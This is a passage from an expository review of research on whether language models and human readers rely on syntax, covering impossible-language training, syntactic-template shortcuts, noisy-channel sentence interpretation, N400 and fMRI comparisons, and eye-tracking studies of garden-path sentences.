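The main measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles. Shuffling within short stretches of text raised perplexity less than shuffling within long ones, and normal English had the lowest perplexity. Reversed text and text with displaced markers had only slightly higher perplexity than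 comparable English.

For the displaced markers, the researchers measured the surprisal of the marker itself, which was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb. The models did learn the counting rules, however, and they learned to count tokens better than words, a preference people could not share. Patching showed that all the models solved the task similarly, by carrying the subject's number forward to the place where the marker was due. The model with the natural rule learned to do this soonest.

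Kallini and colleagues, like Futrell and Mahowald, attribute the models' preference for English to the short distances between related words. If they are right, the preference is for short distances rather than for hierarchy as such. Probing for phrase structure also showed little difference between the models.

### Whether scale replaces syntax with meaning

Jia, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (November 2026) that the disadvantage of impossible languages shrinks in larger models. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity on each altered language exceeded perplexity on comparable English.

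| Language | GPT-2, 117M | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Every second token, then the rest | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on syntax and more on meaning. They classify every altered language as having incomplete syntax, but count its meaning as complete if a fixed rule could restore the original sentence. Such a rule would restore the syntax too, so a model that learns to undo a fixed shuffle can apply everything it has learned about English grammar. The smaller gap therefore does not show that the model relies less on syntax.

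Greater capacity alone could explain the first three rows. If a sentence makes up one in a million sentences of English, its altered version makes up one in a million sentences of the altered language, because the rule turns each sentence into exactly one other. A perfect predictor would therefore predict both languages equally well. As a model improves, the gap should shrink towards zero, whether or not the model represents meaning more abstractly.

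The random shuffle is different because no rule can undo it, and its gap from English grew with model size within both the Llama and Qwen families. A random order of "dogs", "chase" and "cats" carries about 2.6 bits of uncertainty, which no model can reduce. Suppose a model has learned that English puts the verb in the middle but cannot predict which animal comes first. Its uncertainty about the English order is 1 bit, so the gap is 1.6 bits. If a better model assigns a 90 percent probability to the dogs coming first, its uncertainty about the English order is only about 0.5 bits, and the gap is 2.1 bits.

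Randomizing word order worsened prediction by 0.42 bits per token in the smallest Qwen model and by 0.48 in the largest. This suggests that larger models make more use of intact order, although that includes memorized common phrases as well as grammar.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of model size. The Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of mostly normal text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered languages. They only had to learn how the altered languages differed from one they had already learned, whereas Kallini and colleagues' models had to learn everything from the altered text.

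Jia and colleagues also switched off individual layers and added noise to them. This harmed larger models less, which they interpret as a shift from structure to meaning. But larger models have more layers, so losing one may matter less regardless of what that layer does.

A better test would train small and large models from scratch on the same altered text. Mita and colleagues did this only with Pythia-1B and found that text with a fixed shuffle was still harder than English. Text with markers four words after the verb was easier than English, possibly because the alteration removes verb endings and adds predictable markers, which lowers the average surprisal. The shuffle result shows that a model with a billion parameters still benefits from English word order when trained from scratch.

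### When syntax is the shortcut

Models can use syntax as a shortcut and neglect the words, although the usual worry is the reverse. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model that has seen many geography questions with one template may learn to treat the template as a sign of geography. In the paper's best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

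To create such a link deliberately, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, using one template for each kind of fact. They then tested the models with the usual template and with one from another topic. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, with variations on the Paris question to illustrate each kind of wording.

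| Wording | Illustration | Usual template (%) | Another topic's template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

The "Quickly sit" example is not typical, since with random words the three instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time and did slightly better with the wrong template than with the right one. The antonym results are better evidence that the models ignored meaning, because replacing the words with their opposites made almost no difference.

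However, the training data contained few signals besides the template. To avoid obvious clues, the researchers wrote deliberately vague prompts. One stated that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer, which does not specify whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a genre. A model that used the template had therefore learned a real pattern in the data. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they do so from ordinary text.

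Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in models they had not trained. They had the models classify posts as positive or negative, using instructions reworded with synonyms. OLMo-2 7B was 85 percent accurate on templates they counted as belonging to the topic and 48 percent accurate on the others. GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 percent on both.

These differences are hard to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They could not see exactly what the models were trained on, so they assigned a template to the topic if the model answered correctly when the template had its original wording. A model that fails with the original wording, for whatever reason, will probably fail with synonyms too, so some gap was almost inevitable. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know whether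 those models were trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models.

A template also captures much less than syntactic structure does. "The dog chewed the bone" and "the bone chewed the dog" have the same parts of speech in the same order, so a model that responds only to templates cannot determine who did the chewing. A model that is sensitive to grammatical form therefore does not necessarily use syntax to interpret sentences.

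## Comparisons with human readers and human brains

When a model misreads an implausible sentence, the error is stronger evidence that the model isn't using syntax if people don't make the same error. People also let plausibility override syntax, but much more in some sentences than in others. In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) had people read sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter" and answer questions such as whether the daughter received anything. Read literally, the candle received the daughter, so the answer is no. Someone who answers yes has interpreted the sentence as describing a more likely event.

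The table shows how often people gave the literal answer. The figures come from a later talk, *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016).

| Implausible sentences | Literal answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Two words away from a plausible sentence, as in "the ball kicked the girl" | 93.4 |
| One word away | 56.1 |
| One word missing, as in "the mother gave the candle the daughter" | 46.0 |
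| One word too many, as in "the mother gave the daughter to the candle" | 66.1 |
| One word away, shown among sentences with errors | 42.7 |
| One word away, shown among more implausible sentences | 72.6 |

Adding "was" and "by" to "the bone chewed the dog" also produces a plausible sentence, "the bone was chewed by the dog". A model that says the dog did the chewing therefore makes a mistake that people rarely made with similar sentences in this experiment.

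The evidence on passives is less consistent. *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 90 percent of the answers in the 2013 study were literal even for "the girl was kicked by the ball". But *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* cites experiments in which people often erred when asked to identify the agent or patient of "the dog was bitten by the man". The human baseline seems to depend on the task, so a fair comparison should give people and models the same questions.

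### Interpretation as error correction

Gibson and colleagues explain their results with a noisy-channel account, in which readers allow for the possibility that a sentence contains a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

P(intended sentence | observed sentence) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(intended sentence turns into observed sentence).

Suppose that people write about a mother giving her daughter a candle 2,000 times as often as about a mother giving a candle her daughter, and that they accidentally leave out "to" in one of every 1,000 sentences. For "the mother gave the candle the daughter", the two explanations then have these weights:

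- The writer meant it literally: 1 × 1 = 1 (ignoring the small chance of an error)
- The writer left out "to": 2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2

The plausible reading has a probability of about 67 percent. For "the ball kicked the girl", the plausible reading requires the writer to have left out both "was" and "by". If the prior odds are the same, its weight is 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.002, so its probability is only 0.2 percent.

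The same calculation explains the direction of the other differences in the table. An accidental extra "to" is less likely than a missing one, because an inserted word could be any of many words. If the probability of an extra "to" is 1/4,000, the probability of the plausible reading falls to 33 percent. In one condition, half of the 60 filler sentences had a missing, extra or misplaced function word. If readers therefore double their estimate of the error rate, the probability of the plausible reading rises from 67 to 80 percent for the sentence with the missing "to". In another condition, the share of implausible sentences rose from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16. If readers then consider strange events five times as likely as before, the probability of the plausible reading falls to 29 percent.

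The number of missing or extra words only partly explains when readers correct an implausible sentence. Zhan and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Till Poppels and Roger Levy with sentences such as "the package fell from the floor to the table". People often took this to mean that the package fell from the table to the floor, although that correction takes four edits. Readers apparently also consider that a writer may have exchanged two phrases. They rarely do so when the main verb stands between the phrases, possibly because a writer who began a sentence with "the ball kicked" would notice the mistake. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin. Participants corrected sentences most often when one small element was missing or extra, less often when the correction exchanged phrases across a preposition, and least often when it exchanged them across a main verb.

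Researchers also disagree about whether readers make errors while working out a sentence's meaning from its form, or represent the meaning correctly and go wrong only when they use it to answer the question. Wrong answers from models could likewise arise at either stage.

The noisy-channel account may also explain some agreement errors. When people complete "the key to the cabinets", they often write "were", but they rarely write "was" after "the keys to the cabinet". According to Gibson, they may misremember the first phrase as "the keys to the cabinets", since losing an "s" is more likely than gaining one. The error is rare after "a key to the cabinets", where "a" rules out "keys". GPT-2 also makes more errors after singular subjects than plural ones, but its errors may have a different cause.

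### Expecting the next verb

People can eventually work out who served whom, but this information is slow to affect which verb they expect. Researchers study this with the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is weaker when the word is expected. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) took sentences from two N400 experiments and measured the surprisal of their verbs in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa.

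| Change | Plausible | Implausible | Early effect in people | Effect on models' surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | little or none | weak, and absent in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Replace a participant | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | clear | stronger |
| Change the verb's ending | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring | little or none | strongest |

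In the first few hundred milliseconds, people thus seem to respond more to which participants a sentence mentions than to their roles. They register the role error later, when "The hearty meal was devouring" produces a response called the P600. Gibson and his collaborators interpret the P600 as a sign that the reader is correcting an error. They tested this on 24 readers with "the storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…". Ending the sentence with "hearse" produced only an N400, while "antidote", which a reader can correct to "anecdote", also produced a P600.

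Lee and colleagues conclude that models don't use the same mechanism as people, because people respond similarly to swapped participants and changed verb endings, whereas models respond much more strongly to changed endings. However, changing the ending is a less suitable test for models. Swapping the participants lets the experimenter compare the surprisal of the same verb in two contexts, but changing the ending means comparing two different words, "devoured" and "devouring", and one may be more common after "was". Probes also distinguished plausible from implausible verbs almost perfectly when the ending changed, but they could have done so by detecting the ending.

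The results for swapped participants are more informative. Probes on the verb's hidden state stayed near chance for the smallest GPT-2 but reached 80 to 90 percent accuracy for the larger RoBERTa. In both models, Lee and colleagues found an attention head that gave the subject much more weight than the object. They suggest that the models identify the roles correctly but have trouble using them to judge the verb. The attention evidence is limited because in sentences like "which customer the waitress served" the subject is also the noun nearest the verb. These models all date from 2018 or 2019, and the larger ones were more sensitive to roles, so the weak effects may not hold for current systems.

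### Similar words in a brain scanner

Brain scans are another way to test how strongly a representation depends on sentence structure. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they read 108 sentences in a 7-Tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most hospital scanners. Most participants saw every sentence four times, and all answered occasional questions about what they had just read. The results below are from the revised version of May 2026.

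The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those in a set shared most of their words. One set started from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details such as a time or place, some replaced a participant or the verb, and others swapped the participants, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Each set contained 153 pairs (18 × 17 / 2), for a total of 918.

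For each person, the researchers calculated the similarity between the brain activity patterns for every pair of sentences. They did the same with the sentence representations of several computational models, then correlated the two lists of similarities, controlling for differences in sentence length. They also collected similarity ratings from a separate group of 486 people. The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs, using brain data from the language network, a group of regions that respond to language.

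| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graphs of each sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by thematic role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Averaging word vectors gives the two sentences about the cameraman and the director identical representations. The negative correlation means pairs this method rated as more similar tended to have less similar brain activity. The transformers did better but still rated sentences with exchanged participants as too similar. The model that sorts words by role compares agent with agent and patient with patient, so it is sensitive to such exchanges. Before the experiment, Fodor and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that this model would do best, followed by the transformers and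 then word averaging.

The differences between these three models were statistically reliable, but even the best model's correlation, 0.070, accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in similarity ranks. When the researchers included all 5,778 pairs, most of which share few words, every model had a positive correlation and the transformers did no better than word averaging.

The best model also depends on a transformer, because GPT-4 identified the thematic roles for it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's, higher than any method in the table. GPT-4 could therefore distinguish the sentences well, but the brain comparison tested only whether the similarity of a model's sentence vectors matches the similarity of brain activity.

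### Objections and replies

The choice of transformers limits how far the result generalises, because none of the five is a current conversational model. Three (SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI model) are embedding models, and the other two are ERNIE 2.0 and AMRBart. Fodor and colleagues separately tested each layer of Llama 3, and most layers also had negative correlations. Layers 2 and 3 had slightly positive correlations, but the similarities in these early layers seemed to reflect the sentences' length and appearance.

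The reviews that eLife published with *When word order matters* include the objection that a low correlation doesn't mean a model lacks syntactic information. One reviewer suggested training a linear classifier on the sentence vectors as a more direct test. Fodor and colleagues agree that transformers represent syntax and roles, and they revised the paper to say so more clearly. They claim that transformers organise this information differently from the brain. The distinction is reasonable, since a vector can encode roles that have little effect on its similarity to other vectors.

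A more serious problem is that the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the brain data was close to zero. If brain similarity reflected the meaning of sentences, it should match people's judgements of meaning. Fodor and colleagues reply that the two experiments used different people and different tasks. Those in the scanner read one sentence at a time, while the raters compared many closely related pairs and were told to consider individual words as well as overall meaning. This could explain some of the mismatch, but the computational models matched the same ratings well without processing the sentences side by side. It remains unclear how much of the brain similarity reflects meaning, so it is hard to treat the brain data as a standard for models.

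The appearance of the sentences could also have affected the results. A reviewer pointed out that the graph model's correlation was strongest in the visual cortex, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for similarities in visual activity. The ranking of the models did not change.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured similarity. The graph model had a positive correlation when they counted the connections that two graphs share, but did much worse when they compared the same graphs in a different way. For the transformers, a second measure gave broadly similar results. Fodor and colleagues accept that each correlation reflects both the model and the similarity measure, and they consider this mostly unavoidable when comparing such different models.

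The researchers also tested two models based only on syntax, which compared sentences' syntactic trees. Both correlated weakly with brain activity. The models did not account for which words filled each position in the tree, so they could not distinguish sentences whose participants had been swapped. The study therefore supports the importance of thematic roles, which depend on combining syntax with particular words, more than a separate role for syntactic form. Denning and colleagues' participants likewise judged sentence similarity by who did what to whom, regardless of whether the sentences were active or passive.

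One reviewer also asked for separate correlations for the pairs with exchanged participants, which would show directly how much those pairs contributed. Fodor and colleagues declined because the study was designed to compare different kinds of pair and smaller groups would reduce statistical power. The evidence that the pairs with exchanged participants caused the difference between the models therefore comes mainly from comparing plots by eye.

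### Word meaning in ordinary text

Many earlier studies reported that transformers match brain activity well. Most of these studies train a linear map to predict activity at each point in the brain from a model's hidden states, then test it on new text. Hidden states often predict this activity better than fixed word vectors do, which might suggest that transformers and brains process sentence structure in a similar way.

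In 2024, however, Carina Kauf and colleagues concluded that word meaning accounts for most of the similarity between language models and brain responses. Fodor and colleagues cite other reasons for doubt. Shuffling the words in sentences makes predictions of brain activity only modestly less accurate, and even untrained transformers can predict that activity well. In one analysis with stricter controls, fixed word vectors and the rate at which words appeared accounted for most of the brain activity that transformers could explain. Transformers may do better than fixed vectors mainly because they can use the surrounding words to tell which meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank" is intended.

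These findings don't show that either brains or transformers ignore syntax. Most of the studies used texts that weren't designed to separate words from structure, so shuffling may have little effect for the same reason it had little effect on many benchmark scores. The 918 pairs in the eLife study are a better test because they hold vocabulary roughly constant, although the brain correlations for these pairs are much weaker.

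### Reading on and going back

Eye movements show what happens when a reader first chooses the wrong structure. In "the suspect showed the file deserves further investigation", "the file" at first seems to be what the suspect showed. The word "deserves" rules this out, because "the file" must be its subject. Adding "that" after "showed" prevents the misreading, so comparing eye movements on the two versions shows how much the misreading disrupts reading.

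According to surprisal theory, this cost depends only on how unexpected "deserves" is. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 368 people, using surprisal from 409 versions of language models. The models included GPT-2, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and several kinds of recurrent network. For each version, the researchers used 40 ordinary sentences to estimate how reading changes with surprisal, then predicted the effects in difficult sentences. The table shows the average effects, across three constructions, at the word that rules out the reader's first interpretation.

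| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Best model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers look back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before moving on, if readers look back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted reading time reasonably well when people continued forward, though the human estimate is uncertain (6 to 27 milliseconds). It greatly underestimated how often people looked back and how long they spent rereading. At the next word, readers who looked back took an extra 584 milliseconds, while the best prediction was again 29 milliseconds.

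A steeper relation between surprisal and reading time would not solve the problem, because a rule that assigns one reading time to each level of surprisal cannot fit both ordinary and ambiguous sentences. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same GPT-2 surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits, in both kinds of sentence. When readers looked back from the following word, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to move past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in ambiguous ones.

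Better language models, with more parameters and training data, were less accurate because they predicted smaller effects. Recurrent networks that explicitly build syntactic trees also failed to predict the rereading, so the gap is poor evidence that ordinary language models lack syntax.

A more likely explanation is that people reread to repair a mistaken structure, and the probability of a word doesn't measure how hard that repair is. The forward reading times exclude every trial in which someone looked back, so they probably leave out many trials in which the reader noticed a mistake. Paape's (2026) statistical model assumes that readers misread only some of the time, and it estimates the probability of a misreading separately from the time taken to notice and repair it. For example, if readers choose the wrong structure in 30 percent of trials and each mistake adds 600 milliseconds, the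 average delay is 180 milliseconds, even though most trials have no delay. Paape's model predicted reading behaviour and answers to questions better than a model based on GPT-2's surprisal that did not separate trials with a misreading from those without.
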